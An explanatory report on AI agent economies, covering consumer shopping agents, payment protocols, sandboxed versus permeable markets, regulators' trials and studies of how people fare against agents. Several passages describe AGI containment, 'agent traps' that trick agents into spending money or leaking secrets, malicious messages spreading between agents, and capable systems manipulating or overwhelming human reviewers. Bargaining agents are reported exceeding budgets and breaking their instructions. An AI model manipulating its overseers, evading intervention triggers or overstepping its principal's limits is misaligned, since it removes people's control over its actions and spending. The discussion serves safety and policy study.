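# Designing AI agent economies that people can still take part in

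## How AI agents came to trade, and the ways a person can take part

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions such as searching, negotiating and paying, with little step-by-step instruction. A chatbot can help word an email to a colleague. An agent can in theory read the colleague's message, work out a reply and send it, as Ortutay explained in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents that deal with one another across linked digital markets form an agent economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is about such economies.

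Software was trading long before today's AI agents. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of how trading rules have changed, divides the history into waves. Electronic order books replaced the trading floor, and algorithms replaced the clerks who handled orders. High-frequency firms then cut execution times to microseconds. In the current wave, agents built on large language models find goods and services, negotiate over them and pay, often without human supervision. The earlier waves mostly concerned finance, where professional firms owned the programs. The current one extends to hotel rooms, takeaway meals and used cars, and the agents often act for ordinary shoppers.

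### One purchase, from request to payment

Suppose a woman in Ohio wants a child's car seat for under $250 and hands the job to Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in the United States in September 2026. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), describes each step that follows.

She types her request in everyday language in the Muse app or WhatsApp. Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in the cloud with a browser on it. It visits shops, compares seats, puts one in the cart and fills in the delivery form. A separate program on the same machine, the Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Before buying, Muse stops at a checkpoint, a point where a transaction waits for a person's decision, and asks her whether to go ahead. If she agrees, Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a card number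 that works only once. Neither the shop nor Muse sees her real card details. An audit trail then shows her what Muse has done and what it plans to do next.

She is the principal here, Muse is the agent, and the shop is the counterparty. The shop may not notice that an agent visited. Forter, a company that sells fraud prevention to online shops, reports in *Agentic BFCM* (2026), its running count of agents' orders over Black Friday and Cyber Monday, that Muse uses a store's ordinary pages much as a human customer would.

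ChatGPT usually buys through a protocol instead, which is a shared set of rules for how programs exchange messages, prove who they are, or pay. The shop gives the agent a checkout made for software rather than a page to click through. The two routes may feel identical to the woman in Ohio, but they differ for someone who has no agent, because she can use a web page herself but can't easily use a channel that carries only messages between programs.

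### Agent trade in late 2026

Muse is the largest consumer example, and it grew quickly. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta says shopping is Muse's primary use case*, reports from Meta's October earnings call that people had downloaded the app more than 10 million times, and that about a quarter of those who had set it up used it on any given day. Global News' *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026) describes the 10 million as people who had set up accounts in the United States and Canada, which is a stricter measure than downloads. The analytics firm Sensor Tower, cited in EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026), estimated that the app had 10.2 million American downloads within 40 days. It also found that only 30% of users remained after seven days, and that an estimated 39% of Meta's advertising spending in October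 went to promoting the app. Downloads had passed 20 million by the end of November, according to Faisal (2026) in *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday*.

On the same earnings call, Meta also said that more than a quarter of users shopped with Muse and that their average order was $200, according to PostToday's *Meta ปลื้มยอดใช้งาน Muse ทะลุ 10 ล้าน นิยมใช้ช่วยในการช้อปปิ้ง* (2026). Forter measured a similar figure from the shops' side, $229 per Muse order between September and November.

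On Forter's network, Muse placed 53% of agent orders in the week of 23 November, xAI's Grok 19%, ChatGPT 18%, and smaller agents the rest. Over the holiday season, the average agent order was $218, compared with $98 when people bought directly. Agents placed 197 times as many orders in the days around Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season.

That multiple reflects how small the trade was in 2025 more than how big it is now. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that agents placed about one in 6,150 Black Friday orders, or 0.016%. More than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose, but nearly all of them paid for the goods themselves. Reluctance may explain part of the gap, since most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money, according to *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026). Retail analyst Neil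 Saunders told CBS News that he expected more people to pass tedious comparisons to agents, but he would not call Muse's success a tipping point (*Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*, 2026).

Store pages' share of agent orders on Forter's network rose from 15% in the week of 7 September to 80% in the week of 23 November, with protocols carrying the rest. This runs against the common expectation that agents will move commerce off the web pages people use and into channels of their own. The most likely cause is Muse, which shops through pages and which Forter first detected in the week of 21 September. Orders through protocols also grew. Total agent orders rose sixteenfold over roughly the same period, so the protocols' fifth of the later total is about three times all agent orders at the start. It is too early to say which route will dominate.

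All of these are live payments with real money, and many run over the ordinary card networks, since shops treat a one-time card from Link like any other card. Trade in which agents hire other agents is harder to measure. Olas, a blockchain project, opened a marketplace in 2025 where one agent can pay another to do a task, but there is no count of such deals to compare with the retail figures.

### What each protocol is for

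Developers have written many protocols in a short time, and their names are easy to confuse. It helps to sort the protocols by the problem each one is meant to solve.

| Question | Protocol | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| How does an agent reach a tool or a database? | Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic | Gives AI models one standard connection to outside software |
| How does an agent talk to another agent? | Agent2Agent (A2A), from Google | Lets agents from different makers describe their skills and pass tasks |
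| How does an agent check out at a shop? | Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe; Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), from Google | Opens the shop's cart and checkout to software |
| Did the principal permit this payment? | Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from Google | Carries signed evidence of what the principal allowed |
| How does a program pay for a web resource on the spot? | x402, from Coinbase | Attaches a small digital payment to the web request itself |
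| Which agent is this? | Trusted Agent Protocol, from Visa; Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare supports | Lets an agent sign its requests so that a shop can recognise it |

Aldridge points out that the protocols for tools, payment and identity can all work perfectly and still not determine who gets something scarce. Tomašev and colleagues give an example in which two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same date, one mainly for the beach and the other for public transport. Their agents bid, and the winner's agent compensates the loser's in a currency that agents use among themselves. The losing agent can then spend that money on another request that matters more to the person it represents. This may be a sensible arrangement, but a first-come rule or a lottery could give the room to a different person, so somebody has to choose which rule to use.

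### Payments too small to repay a look

Unlike the car seat, much of what agents could sell one another costs too little to justify interrupting a person. An agent researching a question might pay a fraction of a cent to read a page or query a database, hundreds of times a minute. Cards suit these purchases badly because processors commonly add a fixed fee per transaction, which would be many times the price. Under x402, a server answers a request with a price, the agent sends back a signed payment, usually in a digital token pegged to the dollar, and the server releases the data.

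Simple arithmetic shows why a person has no place inside such an exchange. Checking a payment is worthwhile only if the expected saving exceeds the cost of the attention:

p × s > w × t

Here s is the size of the payment, p is the chance that it is wrong and that a check would reveal this, w is the value of the person's time per second, and t is the number of seconds the check takes. Suppose a person's time is worth $20 an hour, a check takes five seconds, and one payment in a hundred is bad. Each check then costs 2.8 cents of the person's time, so it is worthwhile only for payments above about $2.78. An average agent order of $218 is well above that, and at the same error rate it would justify more than six minutes of checking. A payment of a fifth of a cent for a page is more than a thousand times too small. If the agent reads 400 such pages, it spends 80 cents, and a person who checked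 every payment would spend 33 minutes, worth about $11.

The figures are illustrative, and the formula leaves out two reasons to check payments. A tiny payment can do more damage than its price, for example if the agent discloses private data with it or relies on false information it bought. Errors also repeat. If the same fault affects 100,000 payments, finding it once may save money on all of them, so checking a sample makes sense even though checking every payment does not. A person can also cap the total and read one line for 80 cents instead of 400 lines for a fifth of a cent each. In each case, however, she is reviewing a budget, a sample or a rule rather than individual payments.

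Speed has the same effect. Tomašev and colleagues note that autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often won't be able to oversee them live, and limits have to be in place beforehand. They imagine a robot that receives a paid request from another robot nearby. Before accepting, it buys a summary of other robots' locations from a third agent to judge whether the price is fair. A human adviser could also judge the price, but by then the job would have gone elsewhere. A machine-native market is one like this, where the offers, messages, prices and speed suit software rather than people.

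### Five ways to take part

A person who isn't involved in a particular transaction can still take part in the economy. There are at least five ways to take part, and each requires something different of her.

A person can trade directly, buying or selling without an agent. Nearly all retail still works this way, even when the other party is a machine. Meta promotes Muse as able to negotiate, so someone who advertises a used car may well receive an offer written by a buyer's agent. Direct trade needs offers that people can read and that stay open long enough for them to answer. Even then, a person may be at a disadvantage against an agent.

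She can direct an agent, as the woman in Ohio did. Her control ranges from approving the exact item and price to setting a budget and some conditions, perhaps in a signed payment mandate, and learning afterwards what the agent bought. Giving approval protects her only to the extent that she reads what she is approving.

A person can work for pay. An agent cannot carry a sofa upstairs, and a firm may want a person to check what its agents have produced. Workers need no software of their own, but they do need buyers to keep wanting something that machines cannot supply more cheaply.

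A person can own a share of the proceeds, through stock in a company that runs agents, a pension fund, or a public fund that pays dividends. Tomašev and colleagues open their paper with the possibility of a global economy in which agents generate value independently of human labour. If that happened, people would get less of their income from wages and would need to get more from ownership. Owning takes almost no attention, so it is the easiest of the five ways of taking part to combine with machine speed. But a small shareholder has almost no say over what any agent does.

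A person can also help set the rules, as a voter, a regulator, a member of a standards committee or a user with a say in how a marketplace runs. Individual choice can't replace this, because a shopper can decline to use an agent but can't decide alone which rule allots the last hotel room, or how much events in an agent economy can affect the human one. Tomašev and colleagues call the extent of that effect permeability, and describe it as a collective property that no single actor controls.

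A person can have some of these without the others. A pensioner might receive dividends from a market where she could not buy anything, and a courier might get all his work from agents without owning any part of the business or having a say in its terms. A count of the people "involved" in an agent economy is therefore of little use without knowing how they are involved.

The central question is which of the five ways of taking part survive when most counterparties are machines. For one to survive, people must be able to use it in practice, as well as be legally allowed to. If a shop closes its web pages and sells only through a protocol, it hasn't banned anyone from buying, but a person without an agent can no longer shop there.

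## Sandboxed and permeable agent economies

A shop that moves its sales from web pages to a protocol makes one small part of the economy harder for people to enter. Tomašev and colleagues consider the boundary around a whole agent economy, which they call a sandbox economy, after the programmers' word for an enclosed space where software can run without damaging anything else. The name describes the kind of economy they would like to see, since some of those they describe have no enclosure.

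### Origin and permeability

Their framework has two axes, origin and permeability. Someone may build an agent economy intentionally, for instance to experiment safely, or it may emerge because millions of people and firms adopt agents for their own reasons. They define permeability to cover influence in both directions. Influence runs outward if agents bid up the price of computing time and a hospital's bills rise, and inward if a port strike leads agents to cancel thousands of orders.

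Agent shopping in late 2026 is emergent and permeable. Nobody designed a market for Muse, which went to the same shops as everyone else. Agents also appear in places where nobody is trading. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that researchers found 18,000 posts by agents on a German message board. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and were using the board to communicate during a web-retrieval task. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an emergent, fully permeable sandbox would amount to AI agents taking part in the human economy. They expect something close to this unless people change course. The word "sandbox" is still useful because it draws attention to the arrangements people could choose instead.

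An economy can also be intentional and impermeable. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) had 100 agents run a simulated town based on the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents earned wages, ran businesses and set prices for up to 26 simulated weeks, and no money could enter or leave the town. After a while, money hardly moved within it. Only 0.3% of 3,981 menu items changed price. When the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, those agents still held 96.7% of it at the end of the test.

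A sealed agent economy is useless for trade, but it can still produce knowledge. Tomašev and colleagues write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless" because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses, in ordinary money, to be worth running. They also suggest, however, that high-risk sectors may need to test agents in an impermeable sandbox first. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) lists other uses for simulated economies, such as trying out a tax reform, a market design or a set of margin rules before anyone applies it to real households. But the results can depend on the language model behind the agents. When Regmi and colleagues swapped theirs, every outcome they measured changed, so a policymaker who relied on one model might mistake its effects for those of the policy.

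Some economies are intentional and permeable, such as a supervised trial with real customers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs one in which firms test AI services, including payments by agents. Retail Banker International (2026) reports that the trial takes place in a controlled but live market.

Economies that are both emergent and impermeable are harder to find. Tomašev and colleagues allow that some impermeability could arise by itself if people and AI systems find it hard in practice to trade with each other. The trade in web pages at a fifth of a cent each comes close, since it leaves people out although nobody decided to exclude them. But it is hardly impermeable, because the money comes from people's accounts, and if an agent buys false information, the person it works for may act on it.

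### Why no single firm sets the permeability

A firm can decide how open its own service is, but permeability is a collective property, and a made-up case shows how little one careful firm can do to change it. Suppose 20 exchanges connect an agent market to ordinary money, and each has a 5% chance of letting a given crisis through. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one exchange lets it through is

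1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If one exchange closes its connection completely, it loses all its business, while the risk to the public falls by only two percentage points, to 62%. If all 20 exchanges halve their own risk, the figure falls to 40%. A single exchange with no controls at all would raise it to 100%. Real exchanges share software and customers, so their failures would not be independent, but the incentives would still be lopsided. Lowering permeability therefore requires a joint decision, and each exchange would be tempted to break the agreement.

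Permeability also depends on how much economic activity passes through the agent market. Agents placed such a small share of Black Friday orders that retailers would hardly have noticed a complete failure of agent shopping that day. If agents placed half of all orders, the same failure would be a national problem, even if each exchange carefully controlled its own connection.

### Spillover and access

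Permeability covers both spillover, which is harm or instability crossing from one economy to the other, and access, which is whether people can enter an agent economy, understand it, trade in it and contest what happens there. One can change without the other. This distinction matters a great deal to people outside the market, but it is missing from Rohan Paul's summary of the framework, which an economics blog reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Summary of a new DeepMind paper*. The summary presents a single choice between safety and usefulness, in which a fully open system risks spreading crashes and a fully closed one may be safer but less useful.

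| Agent economy | Can harm cross the boundary? | Can people take part? |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated town in Pokhara | Hardly | No |
| Agents selling one another web pages for fractions of a cent | Yes | Hardly |
| A supervised trial with a limited number of customers | A little | Yes, if admitted |
| Agents shopping through ordinary web pages | Yes | Yes |

A regulator who aimed only for "less permeability" might discourage human customers, because they are the easiest to keep out, while firms kept lending to the market and relying on its prices. People would then bear the market's losses without being able to take part in it.

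### A separate currency for agents

One way to manage the boundary would be to give agents their own currency for trading among themselves at machine speed. This would put a layer of insulation between that trade and ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that owners might buy the currency with dollars to pay for an agent's computing time, or convert it into ordinary money to fund the agent's actions in the real world. They want rules and some human oversight for these exchanges so that converting money doesn't undo the insulation.

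Developers have already created or proposed agent currencies, though not as barriers against crises. Virtuals, a blockchain platform, routes all trading in its agents' tokens through a base currency called VIRTUAL. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), VIRTUAL attracts more users as more people hold it. *ClawCoin* (2026) proposes a currency indexed to the cost of computation, which agents must buy to keep running. Tokens pegged to the dollar don't track that cost, and if each agent kept its own index, their price quotes would be hard to compare. A separate currency doesn't insulate anyone if its holders can exchange it freely, so any protection would have to come from the supervised exchange.

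To test the idea, suppose that agents and their owners hold 500 million coins worth a dollar each, and that the exchange converts at most $10 million a day. A faulty pricing agent then starts a panic, and the coin loses 60% of its value within minutes.

The limit does slow the crash. Agents cannot pull large sums out of ordinary markets to cover their debts in coins, and supervisors have time to look for the fault. But the holders have lost $300 million. If a pension fund kept savings in coins, its members are poorer whether or not the exchange is open. A publicly known limit also gives holders a reason to rush to cash out at the first rumour, as depositors do when they doubt a bank.

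False prices can cross the boundary without any money crossing it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of security failures in trading systems built on language models, explains that agents can spread harm while working correctly, if they act on corrupted prices or news. It also gives a simple formula for when one compromised agent can start an outbreak:

R = k × p

Here k is the number of agents that read each message, and p is the chance that a reader both obeys a malicious message and passes it on. The message spreads if R is above 1. On a forum where every agent reads every post, k is the number of agents minus one, so a dozen agents are enough for the message to spread even if p is 0.1. The formula describes malicious messages, but a false price can reach just as many readers. If hotels outside the agent market copy its room prices, the crash reaches them too, and a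 limit on currency exchange does not stop it.

A small human seller may be worse off because of the exchange. For example, a potter might sell bowls to someone's agent for 60 coins and need dollars for her rent. If each conversion costs $3 for checks and paperwork, she loses 5% of the sale, while a firm converting 60,000 coins loses 0.005%. During the crash, her 60 coins are worth $24, and she has to wait behind funds with faster software to convert them. If the currency were indexed to computing costs, her coins would also buy less clay whenever computing became cheaper.

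The exchange could treat her better without giving up much protection. It might convert the first $500 a month for each seller immediately and free of charge. Even if 20,000 sellers used the whole allowance, only $10 million a month would leave this way, which is what the limit permits in one day. The exchange would have to confirm that each seller was a real and distinct person, or bots would claim the allowance thousands of times.

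A retired man with no agent loses nothing directly in the crash, because he holds no coins. But he can't book a hotel room if the hotel sells its August rooms only in the agent market. Tomašev and colleagues concede that their proposed auctions presume active participation, and that people who have no agent, or don't want to use one, would need additional mechanisms. There may be many such people. Retail Banker International reports that research for the FCA found about a fifth of British adults, or 11 million, were likely to use AI that acts autonomously within set goals in their personal finances. The hotel could let the man book by offering some rooms on a web page at a dollar price. Very little of a crash would spread through the page, as long as the hotel didn't copy the price from the agent market minute by minute.

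The supervised exchange therefore reduces one kind of spillover but not others, and by default it makes access worse. The potter's allowance and the hotel's web page restore much of the access with little loss of safety, but someone has to add them deliberately.

### The case for insulation

The usual reason for wanting a boundary is to prevent contagion. Tomašev and colleagues compare agent markets with high-frequency trading, which many blame for the 2010 flash crash, and warn that a similar crash in a permeable agent economy could cause widespread financial harm. Agents still handle too little trade to cause a crisis, but that is a reason to act early, since a limit on exchange is much easier to introduce before firms depend on free conversion. A stronger objection to relying on a boundary is that insulation can fail through any channel its designers overlooked, as the imaginary currency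 crash suggests.

Agents that exploit one another inside a sealed sandbox harm no one outside it, but in a permeable one the same behaviour is real fraud. Tomašev and colleagues also warn of "agent traps", web pages or other inputs written to trick an agent into spending money or revealing secrets. A boundary can limit how much a tricked agent loses and make it harder for the thief to cash out. It does less to stop agents from being tricked, because they have to read outside pages to be useful. It also doesn't determine who pays the victim back. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), published on the British government's website, reports that firms are unsure about who is liable when an agent's payment goes wrong and about what counts as the customer's consent. Paying in a special currency would probably make both questions harder to answer.

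Insulation offers less protection against job losses. Tomašev and colleagues call the displacement of human workers perhaps the most significant challenge of a permeable sandbox. But even if agents use a separate currency and every exchange is supervised, a firm can buy a translation from them instead of hiring a translator. The boundary would protect the translator's job only if it kept the translation inside the agent economy, and then nobody outside could use it. Insulating the money would therefore do little for most workers. For those who are displaced, Tomašev and colleagues propose better training and a stronger social safety net, neither of which depends on a sealed market.

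### The case for openness

The argument from usefulness supports only limited openness. An agent buying a car seat needs to reach a few shops and spend up to $250, but it doesn't need unlimited credit or permission to post on message boards. A designer can open only the channels that a task requires.

Openness also lets the potter find new customers and a newcomer compete with an established firm. But entry doesn't guarantee fair terms. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable agents negotiate better deals for their users, so a person who enters an open market with a weak agent, or none, may get a bad deal. This is a reason to protect people inside the market rather than keep them out of it.

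Finally, openness allows outsiders to see what agents are doing. Researchers could find the posts on the German message board because the agents had written them in public. In a private channel, the posts might have gone unnoticed. But a market can be closed to outside trade and still be open to inspection. Regmi and colleagues' town was closed to money from outside, and they still released the full data from their runs so that others could reanalyse them. The need for scrutiny is therefore a better argument for open records than for open trade.

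Most of these replies favour a boundary with a few chosen openings. The Google DeepMind group reached a similar position in a later paper, though out of a different concern.

### Gated sandboxes in *Distributional AGI Safety*

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, could first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents that hire or help one another. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI would be a single system. In their example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures and a third analyses the trend, and together they produce a financial report that none could have written alone. If enough combinations like this formed, general ability might arise across a network without anyone building or noticing it.

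To guard against this, they propose that agents trade in sandbox economies that are either impermeable or semi-permeable. These sandboxes would be separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through approved gateways, and people would check the agents' code, payments and messages before these had any effect in the real world.

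Full insulation would protect strongly against dangerous abilities escaping or outsiders manipulating the agents, but it would make the economy less realistic. They favour a more practical design, a permeable sandbox in which every channel in or out is known, monitored and gated. Barriers inside the sandbox would divide the market, so that an agent that runs code could not directly call one that holds data.

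Tomašev and colleagues call the remaining difficulty the leakage problem. The market is valuable because it can affect the real world, but every channel for doing so is also a possible route for a catastrophe. Human checks may not solve this, because a very capable system could overwhelm reviewers with requests or manipulate them. The researchers don't claim to have an answer, and recommend trying several market designs, starting with narrow uses that are easy to control.

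*Distributional AGI Safety* is stricter than the earlier *Virtual Agent Economies*, which treats permeability as something to adjust, perhaps sector by sector. The later paper starts from separation and makes exceptions. That is reasonable if the danger is an AGI escaping, since a single leak might be enough. It is harder to justify for an agent that buys car seats, and the paper says its framework is for a future large-scale network of agents, not the agents in use today.

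The paper discusses access less. It warns that unequal access to agents could deepen inequality, and it calls for disclosure rules that don't overburden small innovators. But its safeguards include safety certificates, insurance and, for high-stakes tasks, a deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct. A bank could easily meet these conditions, but if they also applied to the potter's agent, they could cost her more than she earns from her bowls. The paper also recommends keeping the exact triggers for intervention secret, so that agents can't stay just below them. This makes sense against a scheming agent, but a person whose payment was frozen would struggle to contest a rule she wasn't allowed to see.

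Paid work is one case where preventing spillover conflicts with giving people access. Tomašev and colleagues note that a patchwork of agents might hire people for tasks it could not do itself, especially physical ones, and that this makes containment harder. A courier who carries out an agent's instructions lets it affect the world outside the sandbox, just as a bank transfer does. A designer can limit which jobs agents may offer, but can't fully seal the market while agents can hire people.

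Every gate also needs an operator. The paper warns that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could capture the central infrastructure and then disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. Even if that never happened, the operators would have a lot of power over who may trade.

### Regulators' pilot sandboxes

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues recommend testing these ideas in regulatory sandboxes, which are trials that firms run under a regulator's supervision. "Sandbox" has a different sense here, since these trials may involve real customers and money. The paper suggests giving a small agent economy one well-defined job, such as managing a university campus's energy grid, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water supply.

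The trials now under way are in finance. The FCA has two programmes that differ in permeability. In the nearly sealed one, firms work in a secure cloud with synthetic and curated data, according to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* page. The FCA chose 21 organisations from 199 applications for the July to December 2026 round, and they are exploring uses that include safer payments by agents. One participant, the payments company TrueLayer, is testing whether agents can securely start and complete bank payments for consumers, writes Russell (2026) in *TrueLayer selected for FCA's Supercharged Sandbox to test agentic payments*.

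The other programme, AI Live Testing, involves real customers. The FCA says it is for firms that are further along and ready to use their systems in the market. The FCA (2026) announced eight firms for its second group, including Barclays and the payments company GoCardless. They began testing in April, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in early 2027. The two programmes therefore let a firm begin behind a boundary and move to real customers once its agent has behaved well, much as Tomašev and colleagues suggested for high-risk sectors.

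Hong Kong's regulators have a similar scheme. In August 2026 they selected 36 uses of AI from nearly 100 proposals, with technical trials to follow later in the year, according to the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's announcement, *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*. Some trials will examine how one AI system can oversee another's actions. An annex from the pensions regulator, the MPFA (2026), lists payments by agents among the proposed uses.

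These trials test particular products, so they are much narrower than the agent economies that Tomašev and colleagues had in mind. They can show whether TrueLayer's agent pays the right person, but are unlikely to show what happens when thousands of agents from rival firms react to one another's prices, which is how contagion would start.

Who gets to take part in the trials matters too. The British adoption plan reports that firms said places in regulators' sandboxes were limited, and that smaller firms and new entrants found the schemes harder to navigate. The FCA's sealed programme includes work on widening access to financial services for vulnerable customers, and it admitted a charity, the Money Advice Trust. Still, a regulator that learns mainly from established firms may hear much more about fraud than about problems like a potter being unable to convert her coins.

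The FCA is preparing broader rules. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the Mills Review, which the FCA had commissioned to study AI in retail finance, recommended in July 2026 expanding its testing programmes and laying the foundations for finance run by agents, including work on permissions and consumer control. In October the FCA said that it would develop a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). None of these four areas is specifically about customers who have no agent.

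## What puts people at a disadvantage when agents deal with agents

People can do badly in an agent economy even if it excludes no one. A potter whose bowls appear in the same search results as everyone else's may still lose orders because she replies slowly, writes her own descriptions or bargains without help. Researchers have measured several such disadvantages, but mostly in simulations where every trader was an AI agent, so the effect on people is usually inferred from the agents' choices.

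### Slow replies

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which buying agents look for Mexican restaurants or contractors, and selling agents answer them. A buying agent searches a directory, sends messages, receives offers and pays for one. Each customer wants up to three items and one or two features, such as live music, and an order that lacks any of them is worthless to her. Her gain from an order is

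U = V × F − P

Here V is the value to the customer of getting everything she asked for, F is 1 if the order provides it and 0 if not, and P is the price. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the items. If that average is $20, V is $40, so a customer who pays $20 for a meal gains $20 if it is the right one and loses $20 if it isn't.

When several offers arrived one after another, the agents chose the first between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. The paper's abstract puts the advantage of a fast reply at 10 to 30 times, but in the detailed results it was 4.5 times when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, taking the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

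The abstract also calls this an advantage for speed "over quality", which is more than the test shows, because Bansal and colleagues don't describe making the later offers better. A buyer loses nothing by taking the first of three equally good offers, but she does lose on average when offers differ. Suppose contractors' quotes are spread evenly between $400 and $600. The first quote to arrive will average $500, while the cheapest of three will average $450, so an agent that always takes the first quote costs its principal an average of $50 a job.

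Another of their experiments suggests that agents do lose money this way. When the researchers lengthened the search results from three businesses to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted a poor early offer. Most models also wrote to only a small fraction of the businesses on a long list, so many sellers had no chance to reply.

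A slow seller loses orders even if her offer is as good as the others. If the potter's offer always arrives third out of three, a buyer choosing at random would still give her about 33 orders in 100. She would get 13 from a buyer that chose third offers as often as GPT-4.1 did with contractors, and none from an agent that always takes the first offer. The simulation had no human sellers. However, a person who answers within a minute is quick by ordinary standards but much slower than an agent. The market's operator could remove the advantage of answering first with a batch auction, which collects offers for a fixed interval and clears them together.

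### Text that people write themselves

How a seller writes may also influence an agent. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked language models, in three experiments, to choose between two versions of the same item, one described by a person and the other by a model. They used 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each seller's description to a list of features, and a model then wrote a new description from the list without seeing the original.

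A model might prefer machine-written text because the text is better. To account for this, Laurito and colleagues gave the same choices to human research assistants, who did not know which texts were machine-written. They measured bias as how much more often the models chose machine-written text than the humans did.

| Item | Who wrote the machine text | Share of people's choices that went to it | Share of language models' choices that went to it |
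|---|---|---|---|
| Product | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific paper | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Film | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Product | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Scientific paper | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap was widest for products, where it would matter most to the potter. People mostly preferred the sellers' own descriptions, while the models strongly preferred the rewritten ones. For films, the gap was small with GPT-4's text and disappeared with GPT-3.5's.

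The human side of the comparison relies on only 13 human assistants, six for each type of item, who were not real shoppers. One assistant with unusual taste could account for most of the 12-point gap for films, but could hardly do so for the 53-point gap for products.

Some models also favoured whichever text they read first. Llama 3.1 chose the first product 73% of the time. Laurito and colleagues therefore ran each pair in both orders, which prevents a false preference but can conceal a real one. If a model picks the first text 80% of the time whatever it contains, and picks the machine-written text in 90% of the other cases, the measured share is only

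0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%

The true preference could thus be larger than the measured one.

Critics asked whether the models were just responding to effective writing. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answer that people did not share the models' preference, so the text was not more effective for human readers. They add that if "effective" means effective at persuading AI agents, the word only restates the problem. They accept that the test should be repeated with larger and more varied groups of people.

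The potter can avoid this disadvantage by asking a chatbot to rewrite her listing. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of doing so a "gate tax". People would pay it to avoid discrimination, and it would most burden those who can't afford a good model. The tax may be close to zero for a seller with 20 bowls to describe, but it would be higher for someone who has to correspond with agents all day.

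### Advice with a human label

Agents may rely on people for information as well as goods, for instance by asking a dealer what a used car should fetch. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, tested how ChatGPT-4 combines two forecasts. In each round, the model saw both forecasts, how accurate each source had been in the previous round, and sometimes whether a source was a person or a machine-learning program. It then gave a forecast of its own. The weight on source i, when the other source is j, is

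weightᵢ = |forecastⱼ − final| / (|forecastᵢ − final| + |forecastⱼ − final|)

If a person forecasts 60, a program forecasts 80 and the model settles on 72, the person's weight is 8/20, or 40%.

When both sources had made similarly large errors, a source labeled as human got 1.5 points less weight than an unidentified one. For comparison, an unidentified source with no error in the previous round got about 61 points. In the example, 1.5 points would move the final forecast by just 0.3. Feng and colleagues report the 1.5-point gap as significant at the 1% level, but their estimate and standard error imply a p-value of about 0.04, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 25. The machine label made no detectable difference.

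The paper also concludes that the model penalizes human errors more than a program's, but its figures hardly support this. Each extra unit of past error reduced a human source's weight by 0.29 points and a program's by 0.30. The discount was larger, at 2.5 points, when the less accurate source was human and came second. This effect is small, appears in one model, and would seldom change what a person earns from giving advice.

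### Bargaining through a weaker agent

Someone who uses an agent to buy or sell no longer has to reply quickly, but she depends on how well the agent bargains. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over cars, electronics and houses. They gave both sides the retail price, but only the seller got the wholesale cost and only the buyer got the buyer's budget. Each pair of models bargained over 50 products at five budget levels, for up to 30 rounds.

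OpenAI's o3 got the best prices overall, both as buyer and seller, and GPT-3.5 got the worst. Most models earned nearly ten times as much total profit as GPT-3.5 when selling the same goods. Within the Qwen family, larger models bargained better than smaller ones.

The seller's agent made more difference than the buyer's. The gap between the best and worst buyers' discounts was 2.6% when GPT-3.5 was selling, while the gap between sellers was 14.9% when it was buying. If this holds in real markets, a shopper wouldn't gain much by paying for a better agent, but a small trader with a weak agent could lose a lot.

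Zhu and colleagues also found agents breaking their instructions. Some buyer agents exceeded their budgets or paid more than the retail price, and some seller agents accepted less than the wholesale cost. Buyer agents with generous budgets settled too early, although they were told to get the lowest price. A shopper who tells her agent her true limit is $250 may therefore pay more than one who names a lower limit. The experiment involved no people, and GPT-4o supplied the wholesale costs and judged when the two sides had reached a deal.

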